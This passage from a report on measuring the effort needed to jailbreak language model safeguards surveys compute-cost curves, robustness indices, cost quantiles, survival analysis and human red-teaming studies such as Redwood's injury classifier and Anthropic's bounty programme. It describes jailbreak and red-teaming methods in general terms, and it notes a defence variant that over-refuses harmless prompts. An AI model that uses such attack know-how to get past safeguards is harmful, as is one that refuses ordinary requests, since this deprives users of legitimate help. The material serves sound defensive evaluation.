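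An evaluator can add up the computation as an attack proceeds and plot the share of harmful requests broken so far against the running total. This risk-compute curve is similar to the curves for image classifiers, but with computation as the attack budget. Two useful summaries are the computation needed to break half of the requests and the efficiency, or successes per TFLOP, which is the reciprocal of the expected computation per success.

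The table covers three hypothetical models. Every request to a given model is equally hard to get through, attempts are independent, and each query is an exchange of 500 tokens. The last column adds the computation used by an automated judge with 8 billion parameters, which reads 1,000 tokens after each query, using 16 TFLOPs each time.

| Model | Success rate per query | Broken within ten queries | Computation to break half | The same, with the judge |
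|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 99.9% | 1 TFLOP | 17 TFLOPs |
| Stronger, 1 billion parameters | 30% | 97% | 2 TFLOPs | 34 TFLOPs |
| Stronger, 10 billion parameters | 30% | 97% | 20 TFLOPs | 52 TFLOPs |

After ten queries, the success rates for the two small models are nearly the same because the attack has succeeded on almost every request, but the curves show that the stronger model takes twice as much computation to break. The best reason to plot these curves is that a large budget pushes success rates towards 100% and hides differences in effort.

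But the large model is no more robust than the stronger small model, since both fail after the same number of queries. It scores ten times better only because it uses ten times as much computation to answer each query, including harmless ones. An evaluator comparing models of different sizes should therefore also report the number of queries, or divide the total computation by the computation used for one ordinary query.

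Whether the extra computation deters an attacker depends on who pays for it. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately pays for all the computation, while someone who uses a hosted model pays the developer's price, which may not reflect the amount of computation and may be zero on a free plan.

Whether the total includes the judge matters just as much. Including it shrinks the gap between the two stronger models from a factor of ten to about 1.5, because the judge adds the same 16 TFLOPs to every query. There is a reason to count some computation for judging, since an attacker also has to recognise a good answer, but the attacker may be able to do that by reading it. The evaluator's choice of judge is also not evidence about the target. If it is unclear whether totals include the judge, they are safe to use only for rough comparisons within one study.

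The computation needed to break half of the requests also has no finite value if an attack never breaks that many. For a defence that fails on 2% of requests, an evaluator would have to choose a lower threshold, such as 1%, or report efficiency.

### The cheapest attack sets the price

Attacks can differ enormously in how much computation each attempt takes. Submitting a ready-made prompt takes one query. Other attacks test hundreds of variations before each submission. Some also run the model backwards to work out which changes would help, which takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards. A success rate within ten attempts doesn't account for these differences.

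Suppose a ready-made prompt succeeds on 2% of attempts at 1 TFLOP each, while a long search succeeds on 60% at 500 TFLOPs each. By success rate, the search looks thirty times as dangerous. Yet a success costs an average of 50 TFLOPs with the ready-made prompt and about 830 with the search. An attacker who can choose will use the cheaper method, so the cost of breaking a defence is the lowest value of c ÷ p over all the attacks available:

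cost of breaking the defence = minimum over attacks of (c ÷ p)

Halving the search's success rate would improve this defence's average score without making the defence more expensive to break. The calculation assumes that the ready-made prompt works on the attacker's request. If it works on only a few requests, an attacker with a different one may have to pay for the search.

### Cost relative to an undefended model

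Some evaluators report how many times more expensive a defence makes an attack. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did this for a defence against jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several turns. They trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a short analysis before each reply. In this analysis, the model lists signs of manipulation, weighs a harmless reading of the conversation against a hostile one, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse.

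They then ran seven automated attacks on 120 harmful requests, with and without the defence, and calculated:

cost per success = average effort per request ÷ share of requests broken

Defense Robustness Index = cost per success with the defence ÷ cost per success without it

An index of 1 means that the defence adds nothing to the cost of an attack. The formula can be rearranged into two factors:

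index = (success rate without the defence ÷ success rate with it) × (effort with the defence ÷ effort without it)

The paper reports the success rates and the index, from which the effort factor follows.

| Attack | Success rate without defence | Success rate with TRACE | Index | Effort factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 20.8% | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 14.2% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
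| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 4.2% | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 21.7% | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| ICON | 86.7% | 1.7% | 121.9 | 2.3 |
| FITD | 80.8% | 20.0% | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| AMA | 48.3% | 19.2% | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Most of each index comes from the drop in success rate. For Crescendo, the effort per request hardly changed, so the index adds nothing to a comparison of success rates. Effort contributes little partly because every attack had a cap on it. ICON, for example, made at most six attempts per request and averaged about two and a half without the defence, so the effort factor could not have exceeded about 2.4 however strong the defence was.

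Even when attempts are capped, dividing average effort by the success rate is better than reporting average effort alone. In a separate test with single prompts, Miah and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts per request. The defence raised the average number of attempts from 3.5 to 8.0, a factor of 2.3. That average appears to count each failed request as ten attempts, although nobody knows how many more it would have taken. The defence also lowered the success rate within ten attempts from 90.8% to 38.3%, so the number of attempts per success rose from about 3.9 to 20.9, a factor of 5.4.

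The index of 122 for ICON is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes in 120 requests, a success rate of 1.7%. One more success would have lowered the index to about 81, and one fewer would have raised it to about 244. If everything else in the calculation is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate gives an index from about 35 to 1,000.

The index also can't show which attack is cheapest, because each value is a multiple of a different starting cost. Miah and colleagues measure effort in turns for some attacks and in attempts or rounds of search for others, never in money. Suppose a success without the defence cost $0.01 with ICON and $1 with AMA. With the defence, the costs would be about $1.22 and $3.10, so ICON would still be cheaper despite its much larger index.

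Averaging the index across attacks adds to the problem, because one high value can hide several low ones. One rival defence, NBF, filters conversations that drift outside a region it has learned to treat as safe. Its index was 31.3 for ICON but between 1.1 and 1.7 for five of the other six attacks. The index for STAIR, a model trained to reason about safety before answering, ranged from 1.6 to 8.1. NBF has the higher average, at 6.4 compared with 4.3, but an attacker who avoids ICON could break it at almost the original cost.

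A defence can also score a high index by refusing too much. Miah and colleagues trained a second version of their defence with a simpler reward and without examples of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. X-Teaming succeeded against this version on only 0.8% of requests, or one in 120, which would probably put the index above 100. This version also refused 36.7% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 7.0% for the main version. An attack-cost figure, like a success rate, therefore needs to be reported with a false-positive rate. The defence also adds computation to ordinary use, since the main version writes an average of 251 tokens of analysis on every turn of a harmless conversation.

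### If some prompt always works

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) offers a mathematical reason to judge defences by the cost of attacking them. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which summarises his result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. If so, a developer can't aim for an attack success rate of zero and needs a different target.

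The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It starts from the prompts that a policy forbids, which are infinitely many if prompts can be any length, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless words.

For a large number n, the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs this prompt" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short and each outputs at most one prompt.

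Suppose a checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, stops when the checker accepts a proof, and outputs that prompt. The program contains the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length, so for large n the program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker cannot verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

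Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the proof in the preprint. The statements that the checker can't verify are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. The policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. The conclusion also can't hold for every policy, because a filter that blocks everything is a finite set of rules that no prompt evades.

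The conclusion may well be true of filters that still let useful requests through, but experiments support it better than the theorem does. In the Gray Swan competition, for instance, each of the 22 models failed at least once on every target behaviour.

Even if some prompt always works, finding it could take any amount of money or computation. Vassilev's proof puts no limit on the length of the search, and he points out that it gives attackers no method for finding the prompt. He adds a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length, and observes that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens, and an attacker who searches blindly faces the same number. The claim that some prompt works would be true of a system that fails on only one of those prompts and also of a system that fails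 on half of them.

The proof would therefore rule out perfection as a requirement, but it isn't a reason to aim for a high attack cost rather than a low success rate. That argument also assumes that attackers can keep searching for as long as their resources allow. Vassilev adds this premise on NIST's page, where he says the aim is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. He recommends constant red-teaming, updating the guardrails with each new adversarial prompt, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Updates can raise the attacker's costs because prompts that worked against the old guardrails may fail against the new ones.

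It is unclear whether defenders can win that contest. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) compares the gains from using more computation for attacks with the gains from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Attackers gained faster than defenders in every model studied, though the results suggest that larger adversarially trained models might favour the defence in the long run.

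Vassilev's target also has to be well above the attacker's budget if it refers to an average cost. An attacker with budget B can afford B ÷ c attempts. If attempts are independent, p is small and the expected cost per success is E, the formula for repeated attempts becomes:

chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − e^(−B/E)

An attacker with $100 to spend on Irregular's encryption challenge, where a success costs $224 on average, would succeed about 36% of the time. If the average cost equals the budget, the chance of success is 63%. The chance stays below 5% only if the average cost is at least about 20 times the budget.

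## When an average cost misleads

Evaluators use "average attack cost" for two different quantities. The first, used so far in this report, is the expected cost per success, which is the attacker's total spending divided by the number of successes. The second is the mean cost per target, which is the average of what each target costs to break.

Suppose an attacker has two harmful requests. Attempts on the easy one succeed half the time, and attempts on the hard one succeed once in 1,000. An attacker who splits attempts evenly between them succeeds about 25% of the time, so a success takes about four attempts on average. But the easy request takes two attempts on average and the hard one takes 1,000, so the mean across the two requests is 501 attempts.

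If p is the success rate on a target and each attempt is independent, the two averages, measured in attempts, are:

cost per success = 1 ÷ (average of p)

mean cost per target = average of (1 ÷ p)

The cost per success and the mean cost per target agree only when every target has the same p. Otherwise the mean cost per target is larger, because a target with a tiny p barely changes the average of p but greatly raises the average of 1 ÷ p. The cost per success applies to an attacker who will take any target, while the mean cost per target applies to one who has to break every target on a list, such as the attacker who needed all eight answers from defence B.

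### When the mean is infinite

If p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, the mean cost per target has a simple formula when a is above 1:

mean cost per target = (a + b − 1) ÷ (a − 1)

Suppose the average p stays at 1%, so a success takes 100 attempts on average, whatever the value of a. The mean cost per target is 111 attempts when a is 10, 199 when a is 2, and 1,090 when a is 1.1, and it is infinite when a is 1 or less.

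To see why, write S(N) for the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts. An attacker makes attempt number N + 1 only on those requests, so the mean number of attempts is:

mean cost per target = 1 + S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + …

For large N, S(N) shrinks like N^(−a), so the sum of S(N) over all N is finite only if a is above 1. When a is exactly 1, the terms shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

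The uneven defence described earlier, Beta(0.1, 9.9), has a cost per success of 100 attempts and an infinite mean cost per target. Yet it fails on about 22% of requests within 100 attempts, which is a modest budget. A developer who reported only the infinite mean would be giving an accurate but misleading account of the defence.

Every test stops at some point, so when the true average is infinite, an evaluator would see a measured average that keeps rising with the budget. The table shows this for the uneven defence when the attacker works on each request until the first success or a cap on attempts.

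| Cap on attempts per request | Share broken | Mean attempts spent per request | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 9.6 | 139 |
| 100 | 22% | 85 | 390 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 693 | about 1,860 |
| 10,000 | 50% | about 5,500 | about 11,000 |

The cost per success also rises, even though the defence doesn't change. With a high cap, the attacker uses most of the attempts on requests that will probably never succeed. Under the uniform defence, where every request has a p of 1%, the last column would be 100 in every row. Evaluators therefore need to report the cap with the cost per success, because two evaluators using different caps could report costs that differ by a factor of a hundred for the same defence.

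Feng and colleagues model repeated jailbreak attempts with the same Beta curve, so any fit with a ≤ 1 implies an infinite mean cost per target, no matter how many requests are jailbroken early.

The infinite mean depends on an assumption about how many requests almost never break. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that failures decline as a power of N only if the spread of p itself follows a power law near zero, as the Beta curve does. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues for a log-normal spread, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve and very small values of p are much rarer. The mean number of attempts is then finite. It is about 950 if the average p is 1% and about two-thirds of requests have a p within a factor of 4.5 of the median.

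Third, some requests may never break, which makes the mean cost infinite however easily the others break. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta curve could not reproduce even the results used to fit it, because some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never did.

A test with an ordinary budget can't show which of these is right, because they differ mainly in what they imply about requests that nobody has successfully attacked. The mean cost per target depends heavily on those requests.

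### The chance of success at a given budget

An attacker with a fixed budget cares about the chance of success before the money runs out. Even when the mean attack cost is finite and well measured, it can be a poor guide to that chance.

When each attempt has the same small chance of success, an attacker who spends the full mean cost succeeds about 63% of the time, as the previous section showed. Turning that formula round gives the budget needed for any chance α, where E is the mean cost:

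budget needed = −E × ln(1 − α)

Suppose each dollar spent attacking a defence has the same small chance of breaking it, and the mean cost of breaking it is $10,000. An attacker then needs about $1,050 for a 10% chance of success, $6,900 for an even chance, and $30,000 for a 95% chance. A defence that always took exactly $10,000 to break would have the same mean cost, but an attacker with $1,050 would have no chance against it.

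A cost quantile states directly what the attacker has to spend. The 10% quantile is the smallest budget per target at which attacks succeed on at least 10% of targets, and the 50% quantile is the median. For the two defences with an average success rate of 1%, the quantiles in attempts are:

| Share of requests broken | Uniform defence | Uneven defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 18 |
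| 25% | 29 | 159 |
| 50% | 69 | about 9,700 |
| 90% | 230 | about 95 billion |

The defences are almost equally weak at the 10% quantile but very different at the 90% quantile. For a developer who worries about the first few successful attacks, the relevant rows are near the top of this table, where the uneven defence's infinite mean makes almost no difference.

Low quantiles also take less work to measure, because the evaluator only has to break the easiest targets. But the test needs enough different targets. If the targets are 100 requests, the 1% quantile is the cost of breaking the easiest one, and another set of 100 might contain a much easier request or none as easy.

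Plotting the share broken against the budget, as in the earlier curves, shows all the quantiles at once. It also guards against picking a budget that happens to favour one attack. In tests reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. The paper recommends publishing records of individual attempts and failure rates across budgets.

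### How password researchers measured guessing

Researchers who study passwords ran into the same problem decades ago. If an attacker guesses a secret by trying the likeliest values first, the average number of guesses needed is called the guesswork:

guesswork = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the most common value, p₂ that of the next, and so on.

Massey (1994) proved in *Guessing and Entropy* that guessing a secret with H bits of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, takes at least 2^H ÷ 4 + 1 guesses on average when H is at least 2. He also gave an example showing that entropy sets no useful upper limit on this average. The same example shows why an average can mislead a defender.

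Massey took one very likely value and spread the remaining probability evenly over many others. Suppose there are a million possible values, the most likely one has a probability of 99.8%, and the rest share the other 0.2%. The attacker's first guess nearly always succeeds, but when it fails, the search takes about 500,000 guesses on average. The guesswork is therefore about 0.2% of 500,000, or 1,000. By adding more unlikely values and giving them less total probability, Massey could make the first guess as close to certain to succeed as he liked while keeping the average at about 1,000.

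Real passwords have a milder version of this problem. If 10% of accounts share one password and the rest are spread evenly over a billion others, trying the shared password once on each account opens 10% of them, even though the guesswork (the average number of guesses needed to open an account) is about 450 million.

*The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) describes a leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou. Over twenty users, or more than one in 2^21, appeared to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. Guessing such a string takes about 2^127 attempts, so those few users alone raise the average for the whole site to at least 2^106 attempts, even though they make the other users' passwords no harder to guess.

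Bonneau's objection to guesswork is that real attackers give up on hard accounts. An attacker with many accounts to choose from tries the most popular password on all of them, then the next most popular, and stops when enough have opened. He set out three measures for this kind of attack, the last of which was his own:

- The success rate at β guesses is the share of accounts that open within β guesses each.
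- The work factor at α is the number of guesses per account needed to open a share α of accounts. It is a cost quantile.
- The partial guesswork at α is the average number of guesses per account for an attacker who aims to open a share α and stops guessing on each account once it opens.

Bonneau then measured real passwords. For 48 hours in May 2011, a Yahoo! server recorded 69.3 million users' passwords in scrambled form as they logged in. Yahoo! destroyed the scrambling key afterwards, so Bonneau could count how many users shared a password without being able to read it.

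To compare budgets, he converted each result into bits. If β guesses open a share λ of accounts, that result is equivalent to a random key with log₂(β ÷ λ) bits. The table gives his results at several points on the curve, some calculated from the bits he reports.

| Guesses per account | Accounts opened | Equivalent random key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08% | 6.5 bits |
| 10 | about 1.8% | 9.1 bits |
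| about 55,000 | 25% | 17.7 bits |
| about 2.1 million | 50% | 22.0 bits |
| about 106 million | 75% | 27.1 bits |

The estimates for the hardest accounts are rough because they rely on a fitted curve that failed a formal test of fit. Estimates of the average had not stabilized even with 69 million users, because Bonneau was still finding new passwords at a high rate. Estimates of the success rate at ten guesses stabilized with a far smaller sample.

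A website that locks an account after ten wrong guesses should use the ten-guess figure. A company worried about theft of its password database needs the figures lower down, because thieves with a copy can guess for as long as they like. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide about 10 bits of security against someone guessing at the login page and about 20 bits against a thief trying to crack half the passwords in a stolen database.

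Changes that improve one of these figures can leave the other almost unchanged. Yahoo! users who had stored a payment card were less likely to choose the most common passwords, so ten guesses per account opened about 0.7% of their accounts, by Bonneau's figures, compared with 1.8% overall. But opening half of their accounts took about as much work as opening half of everyone else's. A new registration form with a six-character minimum and a strength meter nearly doubled the work needed to open half of the accounts, but made almost no difference to an attacker with ten guesses. Someone who judged the form by an average would have called it a success, even though the accounts at greatest risk were hardly any safer.

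Bonneau also cites proofs that no single point on the curve sets a limit on the others. For any two shares of accounts, some set of passwords makes the smaller share easy to open and the larger one as hard as desired. He therefore recommends looking at the whole curve.

Bonneau's method doesn't carry over completely to jailbreaks. He could calculate the best possible attack on passwords, because an attacker who knows how common each password is can't do better than guess from most common to least common. Nobody knows the best order in which to try jailbreaks, so a curve from red-teaming shows only what the tested attacks achieved, and a better attacker's curve would lie above it. The average number of password guesses is also finite because there are only so many passwords to try, whereas jailbreak attempts can go on failing forever.

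### Dividing work by the chance of success

Cryptographers usually state the strength of a cipher as one number, its bit security. Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024), gives the usual definition. If an attack takes T units of work and succeeds with probability ε, then:

bit security = the minimum, over all attacks, of log₂(T ÷ ε)

An attack's score in bits is the base-2 logarithm of its expected cost per success, which is its cost divided by its success rate. An attack that takes 2^80 units of work and always succeeds scores 80 bits, as does one that takes 2^40 units and succeeds with probability 2^(−40).

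An attacker who tries all 2^80 possible values of a random key is sure to succeed, and one who makes a single guess has a 2^(−80) chance. Between these extremes, the chance of success is proportional to the number of guesses, so the curve of success against budget is a straight line and one number describes it. The curve for passwords is not straight, which is why Bonneau's figures range from 6.5 to 27.1 bits.

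Lee describes a second justification. An attacker whose attack succeeds with a small probability ε will probably succeed after running it about 1 ÷ ε times, which takes T ÷ ε units of work in total.

For a defender, the most useful property of this measure comes from taking the minimum. Write R for the smallest value of T ÷ ε over every attack and every budget. Then no attack with budget B can succeed with a probability above B ÷ R:

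chance of success with budget B ≤ B ÷ R

If R is $10,000, an attacker with $100 has at most a 1% chance of success. A mean cost of $10,000 doesn't guarantee this. Defence B takes about 190 hours to break on average, but its R is only 3 hours 20 minutes because a ten-minute attack works 5% of the time. In the example where 10% of accounts share a password, R is 10 guesses and the mean is 450 million. As shown in the previous section, the average cost has to be about 20 times the attacker's budget to keep the chance of success below 5%. If a developer requires R, rather than the average, to be 20 times the budget, the 5% limit holds even when attempts aren't independent.

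But evaluators can't test every attack, so the R they measure may be too high. Cryptographers can't test every attack either, but they can sometimes prove that breaking a cipher is at least as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem. No comparable proof exists for a classifier that guards a language model.

Two attacks with the same ratio of cost to success rate can also pose different risks. Suppose one attack costs $10,000 and always works, while another costs $100 and works 1% of the time, so both have a ratio of $10,000. If 1,000 attackers each have $100 and act alone, none can afford the first attack, but the second is expected to succeed ten times. If they pool their money, either attack gives about ten successes. Treating the attacks as equal is therefore reasonable when attackers' total spending is what matters, but unsafe when many people with small budgets each try once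 and one success is enough to cause serious harm.

This rarely matters in cryptography, because the chances of success are so small. If a million separate attackers each did 2^40 units of work on an attack with a 2^(−40) chance of success, the probability that any of them succeeded would be about one in a million. Attacks on language model safeguards succeed at rates like 1% or 0.1%, so many attackers each making a small effort are a real concern.

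The equivalence can also fail in the defender's favour. If the 1% success rate comes from a split defence like the one described earlier, repeating the attack on the same target doesn't help. An attacker who needs one particular target has a 99% chance of never getting in, however much they spend.

Repetition also requires the attacker to recognise a success. Lee points out that the argument doesn't hold when the attacker has to tell two things apart, such as truly random numbers and the output of a generator. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, and the attacker can't check which guesses were right. Detecting an edge of ε over a coin toss takes on the order of 1 ÷ ε² trials, and cryptographers often use log₂(T ÷ ε²) for such tasks. A jailbreaker who can't judge whether the technical instructions they get are correct is in a somewhat similar position, because extra answers help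 only if there is some way to tell which ones are correct.

Lee reports that Micciancio and Walter explicitly described these difficulties in 2018 and proposed a definition that covers both kinds of task, based on a general information-theoretic measure of the attacker's advantage. Lee's own version measures the total work done before an observer who sees only wins and losses could tell the attacker from someone who learns nothing from the system. Several definitions are now in use, and Micciancio and Schultz-Wu's *Bit Security* (2024) aims to clarify how they relate.

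### Attacks that never succeeded

Most tests of a good defence end with some targets unbroken. The evaluator knows that breaking them would have cost more than the budget, but not how much more. Statisticians call such observations censored. They also occur in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end, and statisticians handle them with methods called survival analysis.

Suppose an evaluator makes up to 100 attempts on each request under the uneven defence. The two obvious ways to handle the unbroken requests both give misleading averages. Leaving them out gives 30 attempts, and counting each as 100 attempts gives 85. The true mean is infinite, and no method could calculate it from this test, because it depends on what happens after the hundredth attempt.

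The curve up to the budget is recoverable, even if the evaluator spent different amounts on different targets. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time a target breaks, the evaluator multiplies the running share of unbroken targets by:

1 − (targets broken at that moment ÷ targets still under attack just before it)

Suppose red-teamers attack ten targets. One breaks after 2 hours and another after 5. At 10 hours the team drops two targets because staff are needed elsewhere. One more breaks at 20 hours, and five are still unbroken when the test ends at 40. The estimated unbroken share falls to 9/10 after the first break and to 9/10 × 8/9 = 80% after the second. Six targets are still under attack at 20 hours, so the third break lowers the share to 80% × 5/6, or about 67%. The estimated share broken within 40 hours is therefore about 33%. Counting the two dropped targets as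 survivors would give 30%, and ignoring them entirely would give 37.5%.

This method works only if testers stop for reasons unrelated to how hard the target is. If the red-teamers had dropped those two because they looked hopeless, 33% would probably be too high. Testers tend to give up on targets that look hopeless, so an evaluator planning to use this method should set the stopping rule before the test starts.

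In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied survival analysis to attacks on AI agents. Their automated red-teamer tried up to ten strategies, each lasting up to ten conversation turns, on each of 176 prompts covering 44 harmful tasks. They measured cost as the number of strategies tried and treated a prompt as censored if all ten failed. Since every prompt had the same limit, their Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of prompts on which an attack has succeeded so far.

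With prompts in English, attacks succeeded on more than 80% of prompts for the model Qwen3-Next, so its median cost is at most ten strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded on less than a third of prompts, so its median cost is more than ten strategies, but the test can't show how much more.

Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by adding up the share broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. A higher total means that attacks succeed sooner or more often. Suppose two models have the same final success rate of 50%, but one reaches that rate after the first strategy and the other only after the tenth. Their totals are 5 and 0.5. The total is finite whatever happens after the tenth strategy, but it reduces a curve to one number, and two totals are comparable only if they use the same limit on strategies.

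Survival analysis can also recover the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds on a target that has survived so far. For the uneven defence, after N failed attempts:

hazard = a ÷ (a + b + N)

The hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, starts at 1% and falls to about 0.09% after 100 failures. An attacker who will take any target should therefore give up early and try another, where the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. A hazard that rises with each attempt would be a warning that the attacker is learning from failures.

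Talokar and colleagues used hazards to compare languages while allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English, with 95% confidence. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English. The researchers' main explanation is that Qwen3-Next used its tools less well in some languages and so failed to complete the harmful task, rather than that it was more cautious. This suggests that a more capable model could lose this apparent protection.

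Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) used similar methods on image classifiers in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. They fitted curves to the time an attack took and calculated the average survival time up to the latest time in their data. They then divided the network's training time per training image by this average. They called a network broken if the result was above 1, since an attack then takes less time on average than training took per image.

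Their average is finite because of the cutoff, but like any mean, it can be raised by a few images that take a long time to attack, hiding the many that fail immediately. They found that deeper networks survived slightly longer, mostly because each prediction took longer to compute, which is the problem with counting computation raised earlier.

An evaluator can also estimate a low quantile for each prompt instead of the mean. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts a lower bound on the number of attempts before the model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt. At a 90% level, the bound should hold for about nine in ten new prompts.

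The method first trains a model to predict how many attempts each prompt will withstand before the attack succeeds, then corrects the predictions using a separate set of prompts. Testing every prompt for long enough would take too many attempts, so the number each one gets is set in advance, partly at random. Each prompt tested for long enough then represents others that were not.

Suppose the proposed limit is 100 attempts for each of 1,000 prompts. The evaluator picks 200 prompts at random and tests each up to 100 times. If 16 break before the hundredth attempt, each represents five of the 1,000, which gives an estimated 80 failures, or 8%. That is below 10%, so the limit passes, though a formal guarantee needs an extra margin for the size of the sample. The evaluator makes at most 20,000 attempts, compared with up to 100,000 for testing every prompt.

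Davidov and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require attempts on the same prompt to be independent, so it can allow for a user who rewrites a prompt after each refusal. But it requires new prompts to come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who searches for weak prompts breaks that condition, and far more than one in ten of their prompts could fail before the predicted limit.

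## Hours of human red-teaming as a measure

Finding a way past a well-guarded model can take an attacker many hours of work but comparatively little computation. Red-teaming studies therefore often measure the effort of an attack in hours, either the hours testers needed to find a failure or the hours they spent without finding one.

### Redwood's injury classifier

An early example is *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers trained a classifier to filter the output of a model that read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophic actions that a future AI system should not take even once.

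Ziegler and colleagues set a very conservative threshold, so the finished classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. This blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the model could generate another, and human raters found the sentences that passed almost as good as unfiltered ones.

The adversarial training had three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but got past the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The researchers retrained the classifier on the passages from each round.

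Random sampling could not show whether the training had helped. In a test set of 100,033 passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after the training. The time contractors needed to find a failure did change:

| Contractors | Average time before training (95% interval) | Average time after training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
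| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

For tool-assisted attacks, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time contractors spent by the number of successes to get the expected minutes of labour per success.

In the abstract on the NeurIPS website, Ziegler and colleagues say that the time without the tool tripled. The later version of the paper replaces this claim with the figures shown here, an increase from 20 to 44 minutes, or a factor of 2.2. The 95% interval for the factor runs from 1.5 to 3.5, so the experiment doesn't rule out a tripling.

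Redwood also claimed at first that its tool found failures about 1,000 times more cheaply than random sampling. The untrained classifier let an injury through about 0.003% of the time, so finding one by chance would mean generating and labelling about 30,000 passages, which would cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, which cost about $8.

A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair, because contractors without the tool would also do far better than chance. Redwood agreed and ran the comparison without the tool, which is shown in the table. At the same hourly pay, the 20 minutes contractors needed without the tool cost about $12, or about 1/800 of the cost of random sampling. The tool made contractors only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, so nearly all of the saving came from having a person look for failures on purpose.

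Another commenter asked whether the project had worked at all. Filtering had cut the rate of injuries in ordinary use about a thousandfold, but adversarial training had only doubled the effort an attacker needed. One of the researchers replied that the team had hoped for more and had made more progress on attack than on defence. He blamed the small size of the model and its training set, and guessed that a clear-cut failure would still take at least several hours to find without the tool.

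Redwood Research wrote more bluntly in its retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that the project had fallen well short of its target. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury and let it through.

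The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before. Redwood had told them to get the classifier's score as low as they could, so they had no reason to make the injuries obvious. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples without getting much better at spotting injuries elsewhere. If so, the doubled time applies only to the contractors' way of attacking. Similarly, the digit-reading network described earlier learned to resist only the algorithm that had supplied its training examples.

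Ziegler explained in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the contractors could also see the classifier's exact score, so they knew when a change had brought them closer. Most attackers lack this help, and someone who sees only whether the filter blocked a passage would probably need longer.

### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Anthropic's first classifiers went through a much larger test. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find one universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

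None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine got more than six answered to that standard. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on some questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

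Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours of red-teaming by dividing the usage logs into fixed-length slots and counting those in which each participant used the system. They then adjusted the total to fit the hours that some participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that it may be too high, because people may have overstated their hours.

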